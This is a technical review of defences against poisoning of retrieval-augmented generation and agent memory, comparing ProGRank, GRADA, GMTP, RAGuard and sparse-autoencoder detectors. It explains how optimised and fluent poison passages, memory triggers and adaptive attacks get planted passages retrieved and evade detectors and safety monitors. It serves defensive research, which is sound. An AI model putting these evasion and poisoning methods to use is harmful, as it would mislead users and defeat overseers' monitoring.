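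Before any query arrives, RAGPart, the companion method, splits each document into N fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the embeddings of every group of k fragments. Each average represents a slightly different version of the document. The system searches all the versions and returns the documents that appear most often.

With N = 5 and k = 3 there are ten groups. If two fragments are poisoned, nine of the ten groups contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one poisoned fragment has too little influence on an average of three to get the document retrieved, in which case the attacker wins only three of the ten votes. In tests, RAGPart reduced attack success to 14% or less, but with Contriever the share of Natural Questions queries with a relevant result fell from 78% to 54%.

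Both methods would need changes to suit short memories. A note about a colleague's new address may be only ten or fifteen tokens long, so masking a ten-token segment would remove most of it, and its fragments would mean little on their own.

Both methods also assume that the planted document would not match the query without the added text. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that says Mount Everest is in Spain. It matches a question about the mountain's location for the same reason a correct document does, and they argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can tell the two apart.

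## ProGRank: testing whether a match survives small disturbances inside the encoder

GMTP uses gradients only to choose words, then uses BERT's probabilities to decide whether to keep a passage. ProGRank, by Yin, Qi and Cheng, uses the gradients themselves as evidence and needs no language model. It repeatedly switches off random parts of the passage and the encoder, and checks whether the gradients stay consistent. The idea is that an optimised passage gets its high score from a few fragile signals, while a genuine passage matches for many reasons.

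In Yin and colleagues' tests, ProGRank kept almost all optimised poison from affecting the answers. They did not test it on fluent poison or on agent memory, where there may be no fragile signal to find.

### From repeated runs to a new ranking

ProGRank looks at a tiny part of the encoder, a single LayerNorm module, which rescales the hidden activations. In an encoder with 768 hidden dimensions, the module has one multiplier and one offset per dimension, or 1,536 parameters out of roughly 110 million. The gradient of the similarity score with respect to these parameters, called the probe gradient, gives the direction in which small changes to them would raise the score. For each query q and candidate passage p, the method does the following:

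1. Encode the passage R times. In each run, hide each of its tokens with a probability of 10%, and switch on dropout, the random zeroing of internal units that encoders normally use only in training.
2. Compute the probe gradient g_r for each run r.
3. Measure how well the R gradients agree overall, which Yin and colleagues call representational consistency.
4. Measure how far the worst runs stray from the average gradient, which they call dispersion risk.
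5. Turn both measures into penalties and rerank the passages. A gate concentrates the penalties on passages with high similarity scores, since a planted passage does harm only near the top.

The consistency measure compares the length of the average gradient with the typical length of a single one:

Rep = ‖(1/R) Σ_r g_r‖ / √( (1/R) Σ_r ‖g_r‖² )

Suppose there are four runs and each gradient has two numbers. If all four gradients are identical, their average has the same length as each of them, so Rep is 1. If they instead alternate between (0.2, 1) and (0.2, 0), their average is (0.2, 0.5), which has a squared length of 0.29. The squared lengths of the individual gradients are 1.04 and 0.04, which average 0.54. Rep is therefore √(0.29 / 0.54), or about 0.73, and the passage gets a penalty.

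### Why an optimised match might be fragile

Yin and colleagues explain the idea with a simple model of the gradient:

g_r = u + Z_r a + ξ_r

Here u is the stable part that many words support, a is the part that depends on one concentrated signal, and ξ_r is noise. Z_r is 1 if the signal survives the disturbance in run r and 0 otherwise. The alternating example has u = (0.2, 0) and a = (0, 1), with the signal missing from half the runs.

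A disturbance that hides 10% of tokens would rarely remove a signal that often. If the signal depends on one token and only token hiding can remove it, it is missing from one run in ten, and Rep in the example rises to 0.95. The second measure is more sensitive to such rare failures. The gradient lies 0.9 from its average in the runs without the signal and only 0.1 in the others. ProGRank scores the stability of each run and uses a low quantile of these scores, so a few bad runs are enough to raise the penalty. More runs also help, because the chance of hiding a given token at least once rises from 34% with four runs to 88% with 20.

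Under this model, a passage could also escape the penalty by spreading its signal across many tokens. If ten tokens each supply a tenth of the signal and all push the gradient the same way, Rep rises from 0.95 to 0.995. HotFlip passages contain dozens of optimised tokens, so by this reasoning they should be fairly stable. Perhaps their tokens work only in combination, so that hiding any of them disrupts the match. With 30 tokens, at least one is hidden in 96% of runs. Yin and colleagues offer the model as an intuition and don't claim that all poisoned passages are unstable.

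### Results against three optimised attacks

The experiments used 100 queries from each of HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with 50 clean passages per query. Yin and colleagues added all the planted passages for a query to its pool. After reranking, they gave the top five passages to an LLM. They averaged the results over three retrievers (Contriever, DPR and BGE) and three small open LLMs.

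All three attacks optimise tokens. The white-box form of PoisonedRAG plants five passages per query, each with 30 optimised tokens. LIAR-RAG alternates between optimising tokens that get the passage retrieved and tokens that steer the LLM. Joint-GCG optimises a single 32-token string for both purposes.

Yin and colleagues chose the settings using a fifth of the queries. The best settings were 20 runs, both kinds of disturbance together, and a LayerNorm module in layer 3 instead of layer 7 or 11. The table gives averages over the three attacks. Attack success is the share of answers that a judge model marked as supporting the attacker's claim. An answer counts as correct if it contains the true answer and not the attacker's.

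| Defence | Attack success, HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Correct answers, HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.756 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.165 | 0.081 |
| RAGuard | 0.377 | 0.307 | 0.385 | 0.351 | 0.406 | 0.450 |
| GMTP | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.166 | 0.280 | 0.220 |
| GRADA | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.286 | 0.567 | 0.426 |
| ProGRank | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.390 | 0.382 | 0.447 |

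The judge was Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to flag unsafe content rather than to grade answers. A simpler check, which looks for the attacker's answer in the text, gave similar results for ProGRank (0.011, 0.000 and 0.033), so the low attack success doesn't depend on the judge.

The number of answers behind ProGRank's figures is less certain. Several of its accuracy rates are 0.400 with a standard deviation of 0.516, which is what four correct answers out of ten would give. PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA without a defense is 0.940 with a standard deviation of 0.239, which is consistent with 100 answers. Other entries are inconsistent. On MS MARCO, for example, the simpler check gave 0.000, 0.011 and 0.000 for the three attacks, which average 0.004, but the paper reports 0.033. Some numbers may be left over from an earlier, smaller run.

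If ten answers included no successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. But ProGRank scored zero for all nine combinations of attack and dataset, and 90 answers without a success would lower that limit to about 3%. The large improvement over no defence is therefore believable even on the pessimistic reading. The lead of a few percentage points over GMTP and GRADA is much less certain.

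### How fair the comparison is

Yin and colleagues ran GMTP with a threshold multiplier of 1.0 instead of the default 0.1, so the cut-off was the unscaled average P-score. Kim and colleagues warn that this cut-off removes too many relevant passages, which could explain why GMTP gave so few correct answers in the rerun. The default might have preserved more correct answers, but its more lenient threshold could also have let more poisoned passages through.

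RAGuard faced a task it was not designed for. Three different works use that name, as Kumar and Sahaym point out, and the one in this comparison comes from Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*. It combines a retriever trained to rank false passages lower with a filter that regenerates the answer once without each passage. Yin and colleagues used the filter, which scores passage i as

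A_i = (1 − s_i) + λ · max(0, ΔH_i)

where s_i is the cosine similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH_i is the drop in the LLM's uncertainty when the passage is removed. The filter then discards the passage with the highest score.

If five planted passages all claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, removing one leaves four that support the same answer. The answer hardly changes, so the removed passage gets a low score. Even if the filter correctly picks a planted passage, it removes only one of the five. Kumar and colleagues tested the filter against false passages written by an LLM, and no attack succeeded on Natural Questions in any configuration that included it. They excluded white-box gradient attacks, such as Joint-GCG, from their scope.

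GRADA is the more informative rival. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the observation that a planted passage closely resembles the question but not the genuine passages about it. Their method links each pair of retrieved passages with the weight

w_ij = max( sim(i, j) − α [ sim(i, q) + sim(j, q) ], 0 )

It then passes scores along the links, as Google's PageRank does for web pages, so passages with strong links to others score higher. Yin and colleagues used α = 0.4. If two genuine passages have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, and of 0.6 and 0.5 to the question, their link has a weight of 0.7 − 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.26. If a planted passage has a similarity of 0.95 to the question and 0.5 to the first genuine passage, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.55 = −0.12. Because this is negative, the two have no link.

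Zheng and colleagues planted only one document per question in their own tests, because when they planted five, the retriever returned only planted documents and every attack succeeded. GRADA still worked well in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where PoisonedRAG planted five. It also preserved many more correct answers than ProGRank on Natural Questions (0.567 against 0.382).

In Zheng and colleagues' design, the version of GRADA used in this comparison computes similarity with BM25, so it compares the passages' words and uses no encoder features after the initial search. This text-only method came within a few percentage points of the gradient method on attack success, even though the gradient method is designed to catch this kind of attack.

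### The cost in answers and time

When there was no attack, ProGRank lowered the F1 score on HotpotQA from 0.440 to 0.304. F1 measures the word overlap between the LLM's answer and the correct one. The score fell to 0.300 with GMTP and 0.251 with GRADA, but only to 0.431 with RAGuard, which discards just one passage.

One possible reason is that HotpotQA questions need facts from several passages. A passage that supplies one of those facts may match the question through a single name, and hiding that name disturbs the gradient just as it would for a planted passage. If ProGRank then pushes the passage out of the top five, the LLM can't complete the answer. On MS MARCO, answer quality, measured by overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.235 to 0.202. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.175 to 0.225, but the standard deviation was 0.106, so the rise is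 not evidence of an improvement.

The defences also differ in speed. On the same machine, GRADA took 0.90 seconds per query on average, ProGRank 4.73, GMTP 14.60 and RAGuard 118.17. RAGuard is slow because it generates a new answer for every passage it checks, so 20 passages require 21 answers. GMTP needs a gradient for each passage and then up to ten predictions from BERT.

ProGRank needs 20 pairs of forward and backward passes for each candidate. A pool of 50 clean and five planted passages would therefore require 1,100 pairs per query, at about four milliseconds each. The system can't run them in advance, as it can when computing ordinary passage vectors, because the gradient depends on the query. Yin and colleagues' figure of 4.73 seconds is for reranking every candidate, but they suggest probing only those near the top of a limited first-stage list. Probing ten passages instead of 55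 would take a little under a second if the time fell in proportion.

The absolute times depend heavily on the setup. Kim and colleagues found GMTP about 20% faster than a perplexity filter in their own test on two graphics cards, and Kumar and Sahaym measured about half a second per query for a perplexity filter on an ordinary processor. GMTP's 14.60 seconds may therefore partly reflect the implementation or the number of passages it checked.

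The delay matters more for an agent than for a search page. An agent that searches its memory at each of 20 steps would spend about a minute and a half on ProGRank's checks alone.

### An attacker who knows about the test

Yin and colleagues also built attacks designed to evade ProGRank. Average attack success, as marked by the judge, rose from zero to 1.6% on HotpotQA, 3.4% on Natural Questions and 1.9% on MS MARCO. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its earlier level.

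These low rates are encouraging, but they were measured only on the defended system. Making a passage more stable could also make it rank lower or change the LLM's answer less often. Without the same passages' success rate against an undefended system, it isn't clear whether ProGRank stopped strong attacks or whether the changes made to evade it had already weakened them. Yin and colleagues limit their claim to the attack settings they tried.

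In a demanding test, the attacker would hide random tokens and use dropout during the token search, and keep only replacements that work well across many such runs. GASLITE already does something similar when it averages its gradient over slightly altered triggers, so its passages may be more stable than HotFlip's even though it wasn't designed to evade ProGRank. They would be a good next test, since GASLITE also succeeds against many encoders on which HotFlip is weak.

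The attacker can also avoid fragile tokens. MIRAGE documents are long, fluent and full of questions that readers might ask, so many different words support the match. Hiding a tenth of those words should have little effect, so the document would look stable for the same reason a good encyclopedia article does.

### Small pools, fluent poison and agent memory

The evaluation has 50 clean passages per query, so the reranker always has plenty of alternatives for the top five places. Excluding poison is harder in a store with only two or three relevant entries, because ProGRank reorders passages without deleting them, and a planted passage can stay in the prompt after a penalty if nothing better is available. The evaluation also lacks a false positive rate to compare with those of MEMSAD or GMTP, so the fall in F1 on HotpotQA is the best available sign of how often ProGRank demotes useful passages.

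Prepared pools may also overstate the danger that ProGRank removes. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many existing attacks become much weaker in realistic multi-stage pipelines, and that most earlier studies had used simplified ones. An ordinary relevance reranker might therefore provide some of the same protection as ProGRank. But the two that Zheng and colleagues tested left attack success largely unchanged, because a planted passage that resembles the question also gets a high relevance score. A reranker's protection probably depends on the attack, and Yin and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an ordinary reranker.

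The larger omission is fluent poison, such as DEJA, MIRAGE and the black-box form of PoisonedRAG, which have no optimised tokens. Text filters already catch most HotFlip passages, so ProGRank's zeros don't show that probe gradients reveal anything a text filter would miss. Testing ProGRank, GRADA and a text classifier on the same MIRAGE documents, with each losing the same share of clean passages, would show much more directly whether they do.

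Short entries in agent memory pose another problem. A genuine note about which bank the rent goes to matches a question about rent largely through one or two words. Hiding "rent" could change the gradient sharply, and it would have nearly the same effect for a forged note with a different bank. ProGRank might penalise both notes or neither, but it has no obvious way to tell them apart. Like GMTP, it also needs a question to test each note against.

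AgentPoison might be the exception, because its planted records match the victim's query through a trigger of two to six tokens, and ProGRank is meant to detect that kind of concentrated signal. A run that hides each token with a probability of 10% would hide at least one token of a five-token trigger 41% of the time. The gradients for a planted record should then vary more than those for a record that shares the query's subject. A test would be simple to set up, because AgentPoison already uses encoders with public weights.

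## Sparse features of embedding models, and whether they could reveal poison

ProGRank measures how stable a match is but doesn't show what the match is about. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might show this, because it rewrites an embedding as a short list of features, many of which people can name, such as "salary trends" or "court cases". If a planted note about office parking kept being retrieved for questions about rent, the list could show which features connected the two.

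Researchers have trained SAEs on several retrievers to explain their rankings. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested such an SAE as a detector of poisoned passages. The closest evidence comes from these explanations and from detection experiments on other kinds of model. An SAE trained on finished embeddings can't distinguish two texts that have the same vector.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

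An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first turns an embedding x into a much longer list of feature activations h, nearly all of them zero. The second tries to rebuild x from that list. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, used this form on the encoder BGE:

h = TopK( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each feature j has a direction w_j, a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

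Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the SAE has three features: "money" with the direction (1, 0), "housing" with (0, 1) and "rent" with (0.6, 0.8). A note about rent has the embedding (0.58, 0.82). If the first layer scores each feature by its dot product with the embedding, the scores are 0.58, 0.82 and 1.004. With K = 1, only "rent" stays active, and the reconstruction is about (0.60, 0.80).

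Other SAEs replace TopK with a penalty, λ‖h‖₁, that pushes most activations to zero. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch of texts, so a complicated passage can have more active features than a simple one.

### What SAEs have shown about retrievers

The reconstructed vectors keep most, but not all, of a retriever's search quality. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on SimLM's embeddings of 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, then searched with the reconstructions. Kang and colleagues did the same for BGE. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on MS MARCO, which is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.

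| Encoder | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from 32 features | Rebuilt from 128 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLM | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| BGE | 0.3605 | 0.2984 | 0.3455 |

BGE may have lost less because Kang and colleagues added a training term that preserves the scores between queries and passages. The loss with 128 features was about 8% on BEIR, a set of retrieval tasks from other fields, compared with 4% on MS MARCO.

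The features are fairly coherent. Park and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one random passage that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 85.9% of the time for the SAE with 32 active features and 76.4% for the one with 128, compared with 10% for guessing. The SAE with 128 active features preserved retrieval best, but its features were the least coherent.

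Using written descriptions of a passage's features, people picked it out of ten passages 94.3% of the time. With such descriptions, they also correctly predicted, more than 90% of the time, which of two passages SimLM would rank higher. In the first task the other nine passages were random, so recognising the subject was enough. A forged note about rent has the same subject as a genuine one, and nothing in these results suggests that their feature descriptions would differ.

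Editing the features changes what the retriever returns. For a question about the main purpose of a university education, Kang and colleagues strengthened a feature for jobs and salaries, and the number of job-related documents in the top five rose from two to three. Strengthening a feature for learning instead raised learning-related documents from three to five. They caution that the relationship between features and retrieval is still correlational, so an edit won't always have the intended effect.

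*Xetrieval* edited the original document embeddings of the encoder E5-large rather than reconstructions of them. Removing the features shared by a query and a document lowered their similarity on all seven datasets, and keeping only those features raised it. Features active only in the document had the opposite effect. Some of this follows from geometry, since a feature that is active for a query usually points towards the query's embedding. But the features chosen by *Xetrieval* changed the scores more than the same number chosen with an ordinary SAE, so the method seems to find the features that matter most for a match.

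### Three signals a detector could use

A detector could start with reconstruction error. An SAE trained on clean text learns to rebuild common kinds of embedding, so it might do poorly on a planted passage whose embedding is in an unusual position. However, it also rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of clean text less accurately. In Kang and colleagues' tests with 128 features, the mean squared error was 0.00019 on BEIR and 0.00011 on MS MARCO, although neither contained any poison. The detector could also flag an agent's first memory about a new hobby.

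The total error can also hide what the SAE has missed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some models up to 99.9% of the variation in the activations lies along one direction. One SAE accounted for 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. A planted passage that differed from clean ones only in the other directions would hardly change the total error.

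Unusual combinations of features are another possible signal. If p(i) is the share of clean memories in which feature i is active, and p(i, j) the share in which i and j are both active, a defender could compute

lift(i, j) = p(i, j) / ( p(i) · p(j) )

Suppose "rent" is active in 2% of clean memories and "software commands" in 1%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 20 of 100,000 memories. If they appear together in only two, the lift is 0.1, and a new memory with both features is suspicious.

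Clean passages contain unusual pairs of features too, because there are so many pairs. A passage with 128 active features has 8,128 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unusual, 56% of clean passages would contain at least one unusual pair. With 32 active features, there are only 496 pairs and the figure drops to about 5%, but the SAE discards more of the information that the retriever uses.

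A rule built on particular features might also stop working if the SAE is retrained. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE twice on the same model, on average 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no counterpart in the other. They largely fixed this by removing the dominant direction from the SAE's inputs before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Before using this fix, an operator would have to check whether the embedding encoder has such a direction.

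The third signal is a match that depends on features unrelated to the passage's main subject. The similarity between a query vector q and a reconstructed passage splits into one part per feature:

q · x̂ = q · b_dec + Σ_j h_j (q · w_j)

Suppose the note about office parking has activations of 0.8 for "parking", 0.5 for "office buildings" and 0.3 for "bank transfers", and a question about rent has dot products of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 with those features' directions. The features then contribute 0.08, 0.05 and 0.27 to the match. A detector could flag the note because "bank transfers" supplies about two thirds of the match despite being the note's weakest feature.

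This test would suit a planted text whose message is unrelated to the words that make it match a query, such as an instruction to refuse every request. It would be less useful for a false memory about rent, which would match a question about rent through the expected features.

Some clean passages would also fail this test. Kang and colleagues list the most active features of an ordinary passage about divorce lawyers' hourly rates. The fourth is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", presumably because "court" has two meanings. If a question about court costs matched the passage through that feature, the detector would attribute the match to tennis.

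### Detection experiments on other kinds of model

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) studied the models closest in architecture to an embedding encoder. They are four text classifiers from the BERT family, which also includes many retrievers. The attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of tokens to the end of a harmful text so that the classifier labels it safe. The string first activates neurons in the early layers at its own token positions, and attention then carries the signal to the rest of the text. Attacks that started independently converged on the same small set of neurons.

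If optimised passages had a similar effect on retrievers, a defender could monitor a few neurons instead of the whole network. But an attack on a safety classifier only has to change one decision, while a poisoned passage has to match particular questions. Passages targeting questions about rent might affect few of the same neurons as passages targeting questions about vaccines. Text filters also already catch most GCG strings.

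More promisingly, the researchers could interpret these neurons well enough to write readable text that fooled both the classifiers and NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times larger. A detector based on these neurons might therefore respond to some readable attacks. It could also raise false alarms, because honest writers may use the same words.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) is a direct test of SAE features as an attack detector, but on images. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, and the attacks altered an image slightly so that the model would describe it wrongly. The detector, SAEgis, works as follows:

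1. Train an SAE on the activations for each image token, which represents a small part of the picture.
2. Compare 100 attacked images with clean ones and select the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack.
3. For a new image, count how many of those features are active at each token, and average the counts.
4. Flag the image if the average exceeds the 98th percentile for clean images, which should give a false positive rate of about 2%.

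The baseline compared each image's dense activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, both methods worked very well. On a different dataset, the baseline's precision (the share of its alarms that were real) fell to around 70%, while SAEgis with three layers combined usually kept both precision and recall above 90%. When the attack changed instead of the dataset, SAEgis did much worse if it read the layer that connects vision to language, but not if it read the first vision layer.

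This is the best evidence that sparse features can generalise better than dense activations. The false positive rate is harder to judge. Half of the test images were attacked, so a precision of 90% at a recall of 90% would mean flagging 10% of clean images. The threshold also came from only 100 clean images, so two or three unusual ones largely determined it. Reconstruction error, the simplest of the three signals, differed negligibly between clean and attacked images, which suggests it may not work well for detecting poisoned passages.

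In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to search for poisoned training documents. They trained language models about the size of GPT-2 on data in which they had inserted the pair "deploy" and "confidential" at 1,024 places. They mixed 100 poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones and ranked them by similarity to a text that triggered the planted behaviour. They compared three sets of vectors: the model's raw activations, the features of an SAE, and sparse features built into a new type of model.

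All three ranked poisoned documents higher for a triggering text than for an ordinary one. But most of the top 100 documents were still clean, and the SAE features had no clear advantage over raw activations. The main benefit of sparse features was that they allow a smaller and faster index. This search also needs an example of the attack at work, so it would help an operator clean up after an incident more than screen new memories.

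An SAE can do well on a text-detection task for reasons other than its sparse features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a simple classifier on the SAE features of the language model Gemma 2 2B can tell AI-written text from human text. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned for the task. On familiar data, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.998 and the SAE classifier had 0.971. On the COLING test set, which contains unfamiliar text, the SAE classifier did better, with 0.942 compared with 0.856. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 81.8% of AI-written texts, while the baseline caught 53.2%.

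Sparse features again appear to do better on new data, but this advantage seems to depend on reading the original model. When Dugan and colleagues trained an SAE on the fine-tuned model instead, its features scored only 0.831 on the same test. A simple classifier on the original model's dense activations might have done just as well. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers on SAE features performed no better than dense linear probes, and they present interpretability as the main benefit.

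### Two texts with the same vector

*Xetrieval* and the SAEs of Park and colleagues and Kang and colleagues all start from the finished embedding. If a planted passage a and a clean passage b have the same embedding, then

E(a) = E(b) implies h(a) = h(b) and x̂(a) = x̂(b)

Their features, feature combinations and reconstruction errors are identical, so a detector that uses only these quantities must flag both passages or accept both. *Xetrieval* adds three "views" of each document, which resemble embeddings of an LLM's summary, a statement of purpose, and questions and answers. Small networks predict all three views from the document's original embedding, so the views can't distinguish the two passages either.

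Two real texts rarely have the same vector. When their vectors are close, TopK can still produce different features, because a tiny change may push one feature out of the top K and another in. Such a switch between nearly tied features is not evidence of poisoning. The coordinated attack on passage vectors puts planted documents where legitimate ones might also lie, so an SAE on the same vectors should detect it no better than other detectors do.

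Token-level activations could separate some of these texts. Many encoders compute a vector for each token and average them, and different sets of token vectors can have the same average. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the first measures how strongly the token relates to rent. In a clean four-token passage, every token has the vector (0.5, 0.5). In a planted passage, one token has (2, 0) and the other three have (0, 0.667). Both passages average (0.5, 0.5), but in the planted one, the whole connection to rent comes from one token. In an SAE trained on token vectors, a "rent" feature would activate very strongly at that token and not at the others.

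In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that token activations contain useful information that ordinary scoring leaves out. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token, on the last-layer activations of single tokens. They then added up each feature's activations across a text and ranked texts with the BM25 formula, treating features as words. On 15 search tasks, this raised average nDCG@10 from 0.415 to 0.474 for Contriever and from 0.521 to 0.526 for Nomic, a stronger encoder.

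The gain was far larger on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to be hard for retrievers that store one vector per text. Contriever's first 20 results contained 51% of the relevant documents with the token features, up from 2.65% without them. The new scoring formula could account for part of this gain, since Clavié and colleagues changed the formula and the features together. The formula isn't enough on its own for good retrieval, though, because the same method did poorly on a BERT model without retrieval training, averaging an nDCG@10 of 0.245 on the main tasks.

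BM25, run on the ordinary words of LIMIT, found 94.9% of the relevant documents. Much of the information the SAE recovered was therefore about which words the text contained, and a defender can get that without an encoder. About a third of the SAE's features respond to particular words, a tenth to close synonyms, and most of the rest to broad topics.

*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) reports a similar signal inside a neural ranking model. Some attention heads in the model's earlier layers detect repeated tokens and pass this information to later heads, which compute the document's relevance. A memory stuffed with topic words, as in InjecMEM, might strongly activate such heads, but a short program that counts repeated words would also find it.

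Token activations would be more useful than the text if they showed which words the encoder relies on for a match. GMTP and ProGRank already use gradients to look for such words. An SAE could do this without computing a gradient for every query, and could score a memory when the agent saves it. A fluent planted note might still look normal, because all its words can support the match, as they do in a legitimate note.

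### An experiment that would decide the matter

A useful test would compare planted and clean passages that look alike to both the retriever and a text filter. It would need an encoder with public weights, so that the researchers could read its token activations. They could proceed as follows:

1. Generate fluent poison, such as MIRAGE documents or false memories about a user, without copying the target question into the text. As Jung and colleagues point out, a copied question leaves traces in both the wording and the embedding that make a passage easy to filter.
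2. Match each planted passage with a clean one of similar length whose vector lies in almost the same position. The same LLM should write or reword both. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognising AI-written text, which SAE features do well.
3. Train one SAE on finished embeddings and another on token activations, using clean text only.
4. Fit each detector on some attacks and subjects, and test it on others.
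5. Set every threshold on separate clean passages and report the share of poison caught at the same low false positive rate.

The comparison should include perplexity and a plain linear probe. For a vector x, the probe computes

score(x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(w · x + b) ) )

where w and b are learned from examples of clean and planted text. One probe should read the finished embedding. A second should score each token and take the highest score, because averaging the tokens first would often just give the finished embedding again. An SAE with random weights would be a further control. Mack and colleagues cite a study in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on several standard tests, although the untrained SAE in *Xetrieval* did worse than the trained ones.

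A detector would have to process about 3,000 clean passages without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

If the matching works, detectors that use the finished embedding should have an AUROC close to 0.5. A much higher value would mean that the planted and clean vectors still differ systematically. To improve detection, the token-level SAE would have to beat both perplexity and the probe on the same activations. If it only equalled the probe, its features might help an operator understand an alarm, but they wouldn't make detection more accurate. If perplexity did as well as either, there would be little reason to use the encoder's activations for detection.

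A small set of paired notes would help to check the data. Both notes in a pair would give a colleague's new email address in the same words, but with different made-up addresses, one randomly labeled genuine and the other forged. Neither the text nor the encoder contains any evidence of which is which, so every detector should score 0.5 on these pairs. A higher score would show that the data leaks the labels.

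The last stage would involve an attacker who knows the features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that changed or added just one token, using SAEs trained on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In most settings the attacks could switch chosen features on or off, or make a text's features resemble those of an unrelated text, while the language model's own activations hardly changed. If embedding encoders behave the same way, an attacker could hide a suspicious feature by substituting one word, and the passage would keep nearly the same place in the search results. A linear probe might resist that substitution, because it reads the activations that hardly changed. But the attacker could also optimise against the probe, so a fair comparison would need a separate attack on each detector.

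## How the construction of test poison inflates detection results

Researchers usually test a detector on poison that they wrote themselves or generated with a published attack. If all those passages share some quirk, a detector can score almost perfectly by recognising it, and then miss poison written differently. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted one copied question from each planted passage, a strong published filter missed 76% of the poison instead of 19%.

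### Two measures of a poison set

Kumar and Sahaym use two numbers to describe a set of planted passages. Anyone can compute both numbers from the planted and clean texts, without running a detector.

Containment is the share of planted passages that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Length overlap is the share of planted passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean passages.

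Suppose that range runs from 80 to 200 words, and a researcher plants four passages of 35, 40, 45 and 90 words. Three of them open with "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Containment is 0.75 and length overlap is 0.25. A rule that flags every passage under 80 words, without checking any of its claims, would flag three of the four planted passages and fewer than 5% of the clean ones.

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question in front of every passage it inserts, so its black-box poison has a containment of 1.00. Length overlap depends on the corpus as well. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, length overlap was 1.00 on Natural Questions, 0.91 on financial reports, and 0.00 on medical abstracts and legal contracts. The planted medical passages were about 42 words long, shorter than nearly all the abstracts. The contracts were split into chunks of exactly 150 words, so almost any other length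 stood out.

They also built two deliberately crude detectors, one that looks for the question and one that counts words. Each caught all the poison in the medical corpus, with a false positive rate of 0.5% or less. Four of the eight scoring systems in their comparison also caught all of it. A perfect score on that corpus is therefore no evidence that a detector recognises false or malicious content.

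### What 21 published evaluations used

Kumar and Sahaym then checked the papers and released code of 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning:

- Eight verifiably used poison that contained the target question.
- Five used poison without the question but with a length or repetition cue instead.
- Two used neither. One of them is GMTP's evaluation, whose poison contains gradient-optimised tokens.
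- Six did not publish enough to tell.

Length and repetition can be as strong a cue as the copied question. In one evaluation, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones always had 100, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. In other evaluations, researchers repeated the false text two to ten times within a passage.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice, and only one reported a ranking metric such as AUROC. Three tested poison without the copied question, but they reported only how often the attack succeeded, so a reader can't tell how many clean passages the defence removed.

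### Deleting the question

The main experiment used the passages released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions. Kumar and Sahaym tested each passage with and without the question in front, changing nothing else. The retriever returned 99% of the passages for their target questions with the question in front, and still returned 93% without it.

The table gives results for several detectors. The miss rate is the share of retrieved poison that a detector let through at its own threshold.

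| Detector | AUROC with question | AUROC without | Miss rate with question | Miss rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 0.953 | 0.758 | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| DRS | 0.539 | 0.450 | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.729 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned scorer | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Question check alone | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0% | 88.2% |

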